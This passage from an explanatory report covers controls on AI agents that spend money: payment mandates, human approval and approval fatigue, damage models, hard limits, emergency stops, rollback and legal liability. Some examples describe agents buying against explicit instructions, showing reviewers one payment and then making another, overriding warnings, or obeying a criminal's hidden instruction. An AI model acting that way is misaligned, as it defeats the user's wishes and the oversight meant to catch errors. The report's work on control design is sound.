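| Bank, as credential provider | The payee, amount and card fit her limits, and the payment belongs to one particular checkout | What is in the basket |

Neither the shop nor the bank can see what Nadia originally asked for. The company that provides the agent is allowed to sign for her after she approves, and if it does, the shop and the bank also have to trust that company.

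AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker, yet the specification relies on the agent to follow some of its rules. For instance, an agent must not reuse an open mandate for another purchase unless the previous attempt failed. A cautious bank would keep its own record of used mandates. The documentation also defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. If one company wrote a $200 limit as 20,000 cents and another read it as dollars, the agent could spend $20,000.

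AP2 would not have stopped Nadia's agent from moving money out of her savings. A mandate limits only the actions that pass through a system that checks the mandate, and this transfer involved no shop or checkout.

### No party sees the whole chain

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, a Fortune article from August (Luitel, 2026), describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

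The purchase can go through because the user gave the agent general access to the shop weeks earlier. The shop receives a valid token but not the instruction "do not buy it", which stays with the agent's provider. AP2 would help if the shop required a mandate, since the user never signed one for the shirt, but a shop that also accepted ordinary logins would still sell it.

Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request, turn it into limits that the user approves, and attach a reference number to the task. Every company involved would store the same number, and the shop would check the limits before taking the money. The number would have to be short-lived, because companies could otherwise use it to track the user.

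AP2 supplies part of this chain, but it doesn't specify how an agent turns a conversation into a mandate. Suppose Nadia asks for a kettle that works on her gas hob, and the agent drafts a mandate for an electric one. If she approves it without noticing, every signature will be valid even though the mandate is for the wrong kettle. The protocol also doesn't cover one shopping agent handing a mandate to another, how long companies must keep records, or how they should settle disputes.

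### Actions within every limit

A check can show that an action is allowed without showing that the principal would want it. Suppose the factory's agent orders $1,900 worth of brake pads the day before the factory switches to a different make. The order passes because the supplier is on the list and the amount is within both ceilings. The parts manager would have stopped it at once, but nobody thought to add the switch to the table.

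Additional rules help with cases that somebody has foreseen. Kaul and colleagues combine three sources and apply the strictest answer: the agent's permissions, the owner's written rules of conduct, and a statement from the website about what each action does and whether it is reversible. If the owner's rules require a review, a person can approve the action, but that approval cannot widen the agent's permissions. The factory could use such rules to require a review of all orders during a change of parts, but it would still have to know that the change was relevant.

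Checking each action separately is also a poor way to judge the plan behind them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent can prepare a report by processing approved records on the company's own computers, or by retrieving a larger set and sending it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require every permission it uses, but the first would produce an equally good report without disclosing anything. They suggest that agents look for a plan that fits their existing permissions before asking for more.

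### How reliable is human approval?

The main reason to ask a person for approval is that they may spot what the table leaves out. But reviewers miss things, and automated advice can make their judgment worse. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those without the aid did better at monitoring. People with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Approving purchases is a different job from monitoring a cockpit, so the study is better evidence that these errors happen than of how often they would happen in an office.

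By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 per cent of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

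That figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Suppose 3 per cent of requests are bad. A perfect reviewer would reject those and approve the other 97 per cent. Someone who rejected 3 per cent at random would also approve 97 per cent, including nearly all the bad ones. A company could test how good its reviewers are by slipping in a few harmless requests that they ought to reject and counting how many they approve.

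Users also switch approval off. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rose above 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. jc-aiwiki, an anonymous wiki that summarises the same study, gives an interruption rate of 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions and around 9 per cent for experienced users. Some of them may have stopped approving each step and started watching the work instead. That suits programming, where people can usually undo a bad edit, but interrupting an agent after it has made a bank transfer is too late to prevent the payment.

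Anthropic has since made its auto mode, which lets Claude work for longer without asking, the default on several subscription plans. It says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. But Anthropic sells the product and chose the measures, and manual review may be easy to match when users approve 97 per cent of requests. The claim is also about programming, so it may not hold for payments.

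### A reviewer with 400 requests a day

Suppose the factory belongs to a large group whose agents send one reviewer 400 requests a day. If she spends all seven hours of her working day on them, she can give each one 63 seconds. If four of the 400 are bad and she catches half of them at that speed, two get through every day, or about 500 in a year of 250 working days. Giving every request five minutes would take more than 33 hours a day, so the group would need about five reviewers.

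It could instead send her only the 40 requests that seem most serious and let software approve the other 360 if they fall within the table's limits. She would have ten and a half minutes for each. If three of the four bad requests are among the 40, and the extra time lets her catch 90 per cent of them, she stops 2.7 a day on average. The other 1.3 get through, down from 2, and most of them are minor.

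The sorting has to be reasonably good. If only one of the four bad requests reached her, she would catch 0.9 a day and 3.1 would get through, which is worse than before. On these figures, the change lets fewer bad requests through only if the 40 she sees include more than 56 per cent of the bad ones. It could still be worthwhile below that level if the bad requests she sees are the ones that would do the most damage.

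### Which actions deserve a decision

Asking has a cost, in the reviewer's time and in the delay to the work. An agent whose task has 30 steps would take ten hours longer if each step waited 20 minutes for approval. The benefit depends on three things: the probability *p* that the action is wrong, the harm *H* if it goes ahead, and the chance *c* that the reviewer catches the mistake. If asking costs *A*, it is worthwhile when

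*c* × *p* × *H* > *A*, which is the same as *p* > *A* / (*c* × *H*).

Suppose asking for approval costs $10 and the reviewer catches half of all mistakes. If the supplier will cancel a mistaken order for a $20 fee, asking is never worthwhile, because a review saves only $10 on average even when the order is certain to be wrong. If a mistake costs $5,000, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 0.4 per cent.

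Reviewers are also less likely to catch a mistake as the number of requests rises. If an agent asks for approval of every $30 order of screws, the reviewer may have too little attention left to check a more important order, such as one for brake discs.

The case for human approval is strong for large actions and for ones that nobody can undo, such as deleting records or sending a confidential document. A bank transfer can be nearly as final. Approval also matters when an action could harm people outside the company, because the company may overlook that harm. If a factory's agent cancels an order with a small workshop after the workshop has cut the steel, the factory may lose nothing while the workshop loses a week's income. A factory that counted only its own losses would see no reason to require approval. Similarly, a bank that bears little of the harm from wrongly freezing accounts will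 freeze too many.

Companies can reduce the number of approval requests and still keep the important ones. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping the steps that carry out one decision, so that a person approves them together, and reusing the approval while its conditions hold. Uchibeke cites advice from the chipmaker Nvidia that every dangerous action should need fresh confirmation. A company can follow both suggestions if it groups the steps it can undo and requires fresh confirmation for those it cannot. One approval could cover looking up prices, filling a basket and booking a delivery slot, while paying a new supplier would need its own.

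The approval also has to apply to the action the agent takes. Otherwise an agent could show the reviewer a payment to one supplier and then pay another. SUDP, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, prevents this by giving the login to a separate program instead of the agent. That program carries out only the operation the user approved. The reviewer still needs to see the recipient, the sum and the reason for the request, because approving an exact operation gives little protection if she doesn't understand it.

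Finally, someone has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. A request to order brake pads can lapse at the end of the day, since the agent can ask again in the morning. A request to release a customer's frozen money should go to another reviewer, because treating silence as a refusal would keep the money frozen.

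## Limits, emergency stops and reversal

Permission checks and human reviewers miss some wrong actions. The damage from those actions depends on how fast the system works, how soon someone stops it, and how much the company can reverse.

### A simple damage model

A rough estimate of the damage from a fault is

damage = actions per minute × minutes until stopped × harm per action × irreversible share.

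Suppose an online shop's support agent starts giving $15 refunds to customers who are owed nothing. It issues 20 a minute for 90 minutes before someone stops it. The shop recovers 60 per cent of the money, so it loses 20 × 90 × $15 × 0.4 = $10,800. The table shows what each of four controls would do on its own.

| Control | Term it lowers | Change | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | $10,800 |
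| Rate limit | Actions per minute | 20 to 5 | $2,700 |
| Alert and emergency stop | Minutes until stopped | 90 to 10 | $1,200 |
| Ceiling on each refund | Harm per action | $15 to $5 | $3,600 |
| One-hour hold on refunds | Irreversible share | 40% to 13.3% | $3,600 |

With the hold, each refund reaches the customer an hour after the agent issues it. When the shop stops the agent after 90 minutes, only the first 600 refunds have gone out, and the shop can cancel the other 1,200.

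Some controls work better together. If the shop has the hold and also stops the agent within ten minutes, no refund has gone out and the shop loses nothing. But a rate limit doesn't reduce the loss if the shop notices the fault only when refunds are $27,000 above normal. Reaching that amount takes 90 minutes at 20 refunds a minute and six hours at 5 a minute, and the shop loses $10,800 either way. A limit on the total number of refunds works however late the shop notices the fault. With a limit of 200 refunds a day, the shop would lose at most $1,200 a day. The spending caps in the Beer Game experiments were limits of this sort, and they are among the few controls that researchers have measured on agents.

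The model suits faults in which a system repeats many small actions. An agent that deletes a customer database does all its damage in one action, so a rate limit would not help and even a quick stop would come too late.

### When harm grows by the day

A wrongly frozen account does more harm each day until the bank releases it. Let *a* be the harm on the first day, and let each later day do *b* more harm than the day before. After *n* days, the total is

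*na* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2.

If *a* is £5 and *b* is £3, a three-day freeze does £24 of harm and a 30-day freeze does £1,455, about 60 times as much for a freeze ten times as long.

If a bank wrongly freezes 1,000 accounts for 30 days each, the total is about £1.46 million. Halving the number of wrong freezes would cut this to about £730,000, but halving their length would cut it to £390,000. This helps explain why Bank of America's change from freezes to blocks could help customers even though its filter stayed the same. The formula also smooths out sudden jumps in real harm, such as on the day the rent is due.

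### Citigroup's $444 billion order

A hard limit stops an action, while a person or program can dismiss a soft warning. Citigroup's London trading firm had both on 2 May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest account of what happened that morning. Citigroup did not dispute the findings, according to an FCA press release (2024).

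The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares to balance a client's trade. A tool for building such baskets was down, so the trader typed the order straight into the order system. The screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth more than $7,600.

The trader then checked one figure on the screen, the basket's value at the previous day's closing price. The price feed was down too, so the system used a price of −1. It multiplied this by 58 million and showed −58,000,000, which the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

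Next, a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the top 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, counts 65 of the warnings as hard blocks and the rest as soft ones. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. There was no price data, so the soft warning about the value of the whole basket showed only that the value "cannot be found". A last window showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

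| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader entered it | $444 billion |
| Hard limits stopped part of it | $248 billion |
| The trading program rejected part of the rest | $7 billion |
| The trading program suspended more after selling began | $163 billion |
| The remaining orders could still trade | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

(The FCA's figures are rounded, so the remainder does not add up exactly.)

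The hard limits applied to each company's shares separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 of the basket's 349 orders and let through the other 291. No hard limit covered the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013. By the time of the error it was set at $4 billion, which would have stopped the entire basket.

The trading program was designed to spread its sales over the day, which helped keep the total down, but it still sold about $100 million of shares a minute. The trader noticed an odd position at 9:07 and tried several times to cancel the order before succeeding at 9:10:30. At the average rate, the program would have sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

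Nobody else at the firm stopped the order before the trader cancelled it. The team that normally watched such trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. According to the PRA, another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the cancellation.

Citigroup lost $48 million and paid the two regulators £61.6 million in fines. A European share index fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, though the FCA does not estimate how much of the fall Citigroup caused. Cancelling the order could not reverse other investors' trades during those minutes.

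### Why the lesson applies to software

A person made this mistake, but an agent filling in the same screen could also put the right number in the wrong field. It might respond to the warnings even less carefully. An agent typically receives a warning as text, and if the software offers an override, the agent may use it to finish its task.

A February 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, recommends that traders should have to do something active to override a soft warning, such as entering the order details again (ESMA, 2026, available from the Dutch regulator AFM). That might make a person notice the wrong field, but a program can just enter the same wrong number again. For an agent, a company needs to turn the warning into a hard limit or send it to a person who can refuse. It also needs to keep such warnings few, because a reviewer who receives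 711 at once is unlikely to do better than the trader did.

The missing price feed weakened two safeguards at once: the figure the trader checked and the warning about the whole basket. A safer system would not act when a check lacks the data it needs.

Hard limits are also crude, because lowering them catches more mistakes but blocks more legitimate trades. After the error, Citigroup cut its limit for each company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit for baskets. The basket limit is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell, and a mistaken basket worth $3 billion would get through.

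Limits can also go out of date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order if a share's price moved by more than a set percentage. Staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error two years later. FINRA's *Market Access*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, reports that some firms have no procedure for returning temporary limits to their old values. An expiry date on each temporary limit would make this automatic.

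### What securities law already requires

**Limits before an order goes out.** In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker with direct access to a market to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. These financial controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so it can't rely on a customer's promise to check. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

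The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router ran out of control, so a rule alone is not enough. In a shop or factory, the equivalent of exclusive control would be preventing an agent from changing its own limits.

The EU's requirements are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. The ESMA briefing adds that traders must not get round a hard limit by splitting an order into smaller ones. It also says that firms should check the running total of the smaller orders against the original order. That check would catch a program stuck in a loop.

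The EU regulation requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to have an emergency stop that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they use. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset, though the firm does not need a single button for this.

Exchanges need an emergency stop as well. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and cannot cancel them itself. They must also be able to revoke completed trades after certain malfunctions of their own systems, but that power does not cover a member's typing error.

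**Price bands.** American exchanges also limit how far a share's price can move in a short time. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, explains that the price band is set around the average price over the previous five minutes. For many shares, the limits are 5, 10 or 20 per cent above and below that average. If the price reaches a limit and does not move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The SEC approved this system in May 2012 to replace simpler pauses it had introduced as a trial in 2010.

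A price band works even if every control at the firm sending the orders has failed. But the band moves with the market, so it can miss a steady slide. A price that falls 1 per cent a minute stays about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average, within a 5 per cent band, but falls 45 per cent in an hour. The two booksellers' programs also had no fixed reference price.

The evidence for these rules comes mainly from accidents, because investigators can work out afterwards which missing limit would have stopped an order. The rules do not cover a retailer's refund agent. For agents that move money, the consultancy KPMG's *Your money, their agent* recommends similar measures, including hard limits on amounts and speed and a quick way to shut the agent off. These recommendations are professional opinion, and KPMG reports no tests of them.

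### What an emergency stop has to do

Ending the agent's program is only part of an emergency stop. Suppose a grocery chain's ordering agent misreads its sales data and a manager halts it at 10 a.m. By then 140 orders are waiting in a queue, a price change is due at midnight, and the agent's logins to 60 suppliers still work. Unless the stop deals with these too, the queued orders will go out and the prices will change. A complete stop therefore has several steps:

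1. The software that sends orders refuses anything new from the agent, whatever the agent itself does.
2. Staff cancel the actions waiting in queues and schedules.
3. They withdraw the logins of the agent and its sub-agents.
4. They list everything that has already gone out, so they can contact the suppliers.
5. People take over the urgent work.

If the chain withdraws the logins before cancelling the orders, it might lock itself out of a supplier's cancellation page. It can avoid this by giving staff a separate login that can cancel orders but not place them.

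An emergency stop also has to work under pressure. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to stop the orders, and the first repairs at Knight Capital spread the fault to more servers. The EU regulation requires firms to test their emergency arrangements every year and to know the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. If the grocery chain labelled its agents' actions in a similar way, it could halt the dairy orders without stopping the others.

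A company's emergency stop can halt only systems that the company controls. Reid and colleagues describe this limit for controls on agents in general. If the chain's agent has already asked a haulier's agent to book lorries, the chain needs the haulier to cancel them. It would help if the two companies agreed in advance on how to make such a request.

Running a business by hand after its AI agent is stopped takes preparation. If a retail chain's agent normally places 3,000 orders a day and an employee needs 12 minutes for each, ten employees working seven hours can place only 350. The chain has to decide beforehand which 350 matter most, perhaps those for fresh food and baby milk. Staff also need access to current stock figures and suppliers' phone numbers without relying on the agent.

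### When stopping does harm

A faulty system may still do useful work, so stopping it can cost more than letting it run. Suppose a medical supplier's agent sends out 600 orders an hour, and a fault makes 1 per cent of them wrong. If each wrong order costs $200, letting the agent run costs $1,200 an hour. If a full stop would delay hospital deliveries and cost $5,000 an hour, it is the worse choice. If the fault affected 10 per cent of orders, letting the agent run would cost $12,000 an hour, and the supplier should stop it.

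A partial stop may be better than either. If all the wrong orders come from one warehouse that handles a tenth of the work, stopping only that warehouse might cost $500 an hour and prevent all $1,200 of the harm.

Stopping can also leave a job half done. A program might take money out of one account and halt before paying it into another. A trading firm that withdraws from the market may still hold shares it meant to sell, and lose money if their price falls. The EU regulation therefore requires a firm to be able to shut down its trading systems without disrupting the market, and to have another way of managing its outstanding orders and positions.

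An emergency stop for a system that freezes bank accounts should halt new freezes but let releases continue. If a bank discovers that its fraud filter is faulty and switches off the whole system, it may also switch off the part that releases honest customers' accounts. The bank will miss some fraud while new freezes are halted, so it may prefer to replace them with short holds until it has repaired the filter.

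### Trying a system out first

A company can find some of a system's faults before they do any harm by running it without carrying out its decisions. For example, a bank can feed real payments to a new fraud filter and record which accounts it would have frozen, while the old filter still makes the decisions. If the new filter flags 900 accounts in two weeks, and staff check a random 100 and find that 85 belong to honest customers, the bank has learned that the filter is usually wrong without freezing any accounts. But the bank can't undo the thefts that a better filter would have stopped during the trial.

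Such a trial also leaves out other people's reactions. If one of the two booksellers had tested its pricing rule this way, its rival would not have seen the prices or responded to them, so the upward spiral would not have appeared. A test also has to follow an action from start to finish. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its trading systems one at a time but not how an order passed from one to the next.

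The next step is gradual release, in which the system acts on a small share of cases before it handles them all. The EU regulation requires firms to set limits on the number of securities, the size of orders and the number of markets before they deploy a trading algorithm.

A small release can miss rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in 2,000 tasks and a company lets its agent handle 1 per cent of 50,000 daily tasks. After a week the agent has handled 3,500, and there is still a 17 per cent chance that the fault has not appeared. If it does appear, each affected customer in that early group suffers the same harm as they would after a full release, and some harm, such as a missed rent deadline, can't be undone.

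### Undoing what a system has done

**Idempotent requests.** A request is idempotent if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once, as with the numbered orders described earlier. Restoring an agent after a crash can defeat this protection. Suppose an agent pays a $900 invoice at 10:05, then crashes, and the company restores it from a copy saved at 10:00. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it may pay again under a new number. Restoring the copy could also bring back a permission that someone withdrew at 10:02.

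*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several systems that address such problems. One of them, ACRFence, keeps a separate log of irreversible actions and checks it when restoring an agent. Its developers demonstrated the attacks it is meant to prevent and built a prototype, but the log works only if someone has correctly identified which actions are irreversible. Idempotent requests can prevent a duplicate payment to a fraudster but can't recover the original payment.

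A **compensating transaction** is a second action that cancels out the first as far as possible. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea to the saga, a 1987 database method by Garcia-Molina and Salem. If a shop reserves a sofa, charges the customer and then finds no courier, it would undo the steps in reverse order by refunding the customer and then releasing the sofa.

Each step that reverses an earlier one needs its own authority and can itself fail. An agent allowed to charge a card may not be allowed to refund it. Researchers have adapted sagas to agents in systems such as SagaLLM, in which a language model works out the reversal steps when it plans the task, so a poor plan may include poor reversal steps. *POLAR* is designed to show a person the recovery steps before they approve an action, which would let them see if the action cannot be reversed.

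Compensation works least well on physical goods. A carrier can collect cargo it delivered to the wrong factory, but it can't recover the days the right factory stood idle.

Finding what to reverse may be the harder problem. Suppose an agent stores a wrong price on Monday and someone corrects it on Friday, after 2,000 orders. Unless the agent recorded which orders used that price, staff have to check all 2,000. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and finds that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments is even rarer.

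Newer systems restore more of an agent's working environment. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent and its environment to an earlier point and lets the agent keep what it learned from the failed attempt. This suits programming tasks, where most of the damage is in files. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares recovery systems from 2026, none of which removes the need to sort out effects that have already reached another company. Researchers have demonstrated or tested several of these systems, mostly in preprints, but this is far from showing that they would save a retailer money.

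**Delayed settlement.** A company can also wait before making an action final, as the shop did with its one-hour hold on refunds. The delay helps only if a person or system checks for mistakes during it. It also slows every legitimate payment, and if a house sale falls through because the money arrived a day late, the harm can't be undone.

### Freezes that expire and money to live on

A bank can set every freeze to end after, say, three days unless a named employee renews it and gives a reason. The EU's rule on repeated trades similarly lets the system continue only after a fresh human decision. If software renewed the freezes automatically, they would last until somebody noticed.

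Whether expiry does more good than harm depends on the filter's precision. Suppose 100 freezes go unreviewed and would each last 30 days without expiry. Ending them after three days saves each honest customer £1,431 by the earlier formula. Suppose each fraudster released early takes £1,000. With the weaker fraud filter described earlier, about 93 of the 100 customers are honest, so expiry saves them about £133,000 and lets about £7,000 of fraud through. If 90 of the 100 were fraudsters, expiry would save honest customers £14,310 and let £90,000 of fraud through. On these figures, expiry is worthwhile if the filter's precision is below about 59 per cent.

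A bank can't let a freeze expire where the law requires it to continue, as with sanctions. Expiry also doesn't help a customer whose rent was due before the freeze ended.

During longer reviews, the bank could allow hardship payments, either as a small weekly sum or directly to a landlord or electricity company. If it releases £150 a week during a four-week review, a fraudster can take at most £600, while an honest customer can still buy food. Paying the landlord directly is safer still, because a thief would find it harder to turn someone else's rent into cash. Money-laundering or sanctions law may require the bank to get permission first.

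No published trial seems to have tested expiring freezes or hardship payments in automated fraud control, so the argument for them relies on reasoning and on what happened to people who had neither. Hardship payments have to start early, because a first payment in the third week can cover the next electricity bill but can't reverse an eviction that has already happened.

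## Who is responsible when the system acts

When a company can't reverse what its system did, someone has to bear the loss. If the factory's program orders $60,000 worth of brake discs and the supplier refuses to cancel, either the factory pays for parts it doesn't need or the supplier absorbs the cost of making them. Under contract law, the factory will usually have to pay. It is less certain who bears the loss when a bank customer gives an agent a login and the agent misuses it. In November 2026, several American banks warned customers that the loss could be theirs.

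### Does the system's act bind its deployer?

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that nearly every US state except New York has adopted. Section 14 sets three rules for contracts made by programs. Two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or read the terms. A program and a person can form one if the person does something they are free to refuse, such as clicking a button, and has reason to know that this will complete the deal. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. The Consumer Bankers Association's white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) suggests that the first rule may prove useful for AI agents, though the rule long predates them.

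The factory therefore can't avoid the order by showing that nobody read it. But section 14 doesn't settle whose act the order was. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments treat a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act beyond their preset instructions, and left the courts to adapt the law if that happened.

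Under the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. An unexpected result alone does not change this.

Under another article of the Model Law, the other party can't rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Suppose the supplier normally sells the factory 900 brake discs a year and receives an order for 900,000. The supplier should probably check with the factory before buying steel to fill the order. An order for $60,000 is large but believable, so the factory would have to pay.

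The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and a country can change or omit any part. It is also unclear who "uses" a system that several companies run together. When Nadia's shopping agent buys a kettle, she sets the task, but a software firm operates the agent and can quickly change how it behaves. Nadia more likely counts as the user because the agent was buying for her.

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) concerned what the airline's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Moffatt asked about the fares after his grandmother died, and the chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. He paid about C$1,640 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto. Air Canada then refused the reduction because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer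 had included a link to the page with the correct policy.

Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

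The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not enforce the chatbot's answer as a contract. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defeat a negligence claim like this, whereas the Model Law binds users however careful they were. The tribunal's decisions do not bind the courts, but a company that blames its chatbot is unlikely to succeed elsewhere, since a program is not a legal person.

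### Can a company undo a deal its system made?

A company may accept that a program made a deal and still want to cancel it. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's courts decided in 2019 and, on appeal, in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform and posted its own offers there. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to post offers on the same platform.

On 19 April 2017, the program that posted Quoine's own offers to trade ether for bitcoin stopped working because Quoine had failed to update it after changing some passwords. Without those offers, B2C2's program didn't have enough data to calculate a price. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for this situation. That was about 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin.

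Some of Quoine's customers had borrowed ether. At the new price, their collateral appeared too small to cover their debts, so the platform automatically bought ether for them to repay the loans. The best available offers came from B2C2, which sold about 309 ether for roughly 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine noticed the trades the next day and reversed them without B2C2's consent. B2C2 sued, and the courts found that the reversal was a breach of contract. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible, and the courts refused to add an exception for mistakes. Quoine also pointed to a separate risk document that let it cancel trades at abnormal prices, but that document was not part of its contract with B2C2.

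Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had never meant to pay such prices. Under Singapore law, a contract can be void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known and took unfair advantage. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

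Four of the five appeal judges looked at what Boonen knew and intended from the time he wrote the program until the trades happened. They accepted that he had not chosen the fallback price to exploit other people's mistakes. They also thought the customers were mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about a term of the trades.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, arguing that the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so he would have let Quoine undo the trades. His test fits the facts better in one respect, because nobody at B2C2 was watching when the sales happened, and what Boonen thought months earlier has little bearing on whether it was fair to keep the money. But the majority's test gives traders more certainty, since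 under it a deal does not become doubtful just because someone looks at the price the next morning.

The trial judge would not order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, whose price had since risen sharply, and left B2C2 to claim damages instead. He also found that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2, but the appeal court disagreed.

The majority's approach is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. Boonen chose the price of 10 himself, but if an agent had worked it out, no person's thoughts would explain it. The trial judge expressly limited his reasoning to programs that do only what their programmers told them to do, and left the law on more independent systems for later cases.

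Under UETA, a person who makes a mistake when dealing with a program, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a seller's website, can cancel the transaction if the program gave no chance to correct the mistake. The person must act promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. The owner of a program that makes a similar mistake has no matching right. A company that wants to reverse bad deals should therefore include that right in its contracts, along with a definition of a clearly wrong price and a short deadline for reversing the deal.

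### Who pays when a customer's agent pays wrongly?

In the United States, responsibility for payments from a consumer's bank account depends largely on Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. The regulation, as reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, treats a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

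A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days owes at most $50 for unauthorised transfers, and a slower report can raise this to $500, according to Money Talks News' *Trump's CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions*. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorised withdrawal within 60 days of the statement may also have to bear later losses that a report would have prevented. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised.

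The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the "access device" to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, commentary from the consumer regulator CFPB, lists cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer as access devices. A banking password that lets its holder move money probably qualifies, but a connection that can only read balances probably does not.

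The CFPB's official commentary (2016) gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. Suppose Tom lends his sister his bank card and PIN to take out $100, and she takes out $800. Tom bears the whole loss unless he had already told the bank that she could no longer use the card.

An AI agent doesn't fit this rule neatly, because the regulation refers to a "person", but the customer bears the loss under either reading. If the person is the firm that runs the agent, the customer gave that firm the password, and the exclusion applies. If the agent is the customer's tool, she made the transfer herself.

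She has a better argument if she gave the agent her password only to categorise her spending. The commentary describes someone who had authority to make transfers and went too far, whereas her agent had no authority to make any. But the exclusion itself applies to anyone who received the access device, whether or not they had authority to make transfers. If she reports a $4,000 transfer the next day, she could lose $50 or the full $4,000, depending on which reading applies.

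It is similarly unclear whether the exclusion applies when an agent follows a criminal's hidden instruction. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that it does not apply if a third party obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. In this case, however, the customer willingly gave the agent the password, and the criminal misled the agent into using it without ever having it themselves.

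Nadia would have a weak case over the transfer even if she lived in America. Her agent moved money between her own accounts, and she received the kettle, so her bank could argue that she benefited. The savings bonus she lost isn't a transfer.

Credit cards follow a different federal rule, Regulation Z. A payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says this arguably covers an agent acting outside its actual authority. But the cardholder can dispute a purchase of goods they did not accept, and in practice the shop then bears the loss. The factory has neither protection for its purchases by bank transfer, because state commercial law governs business payments.

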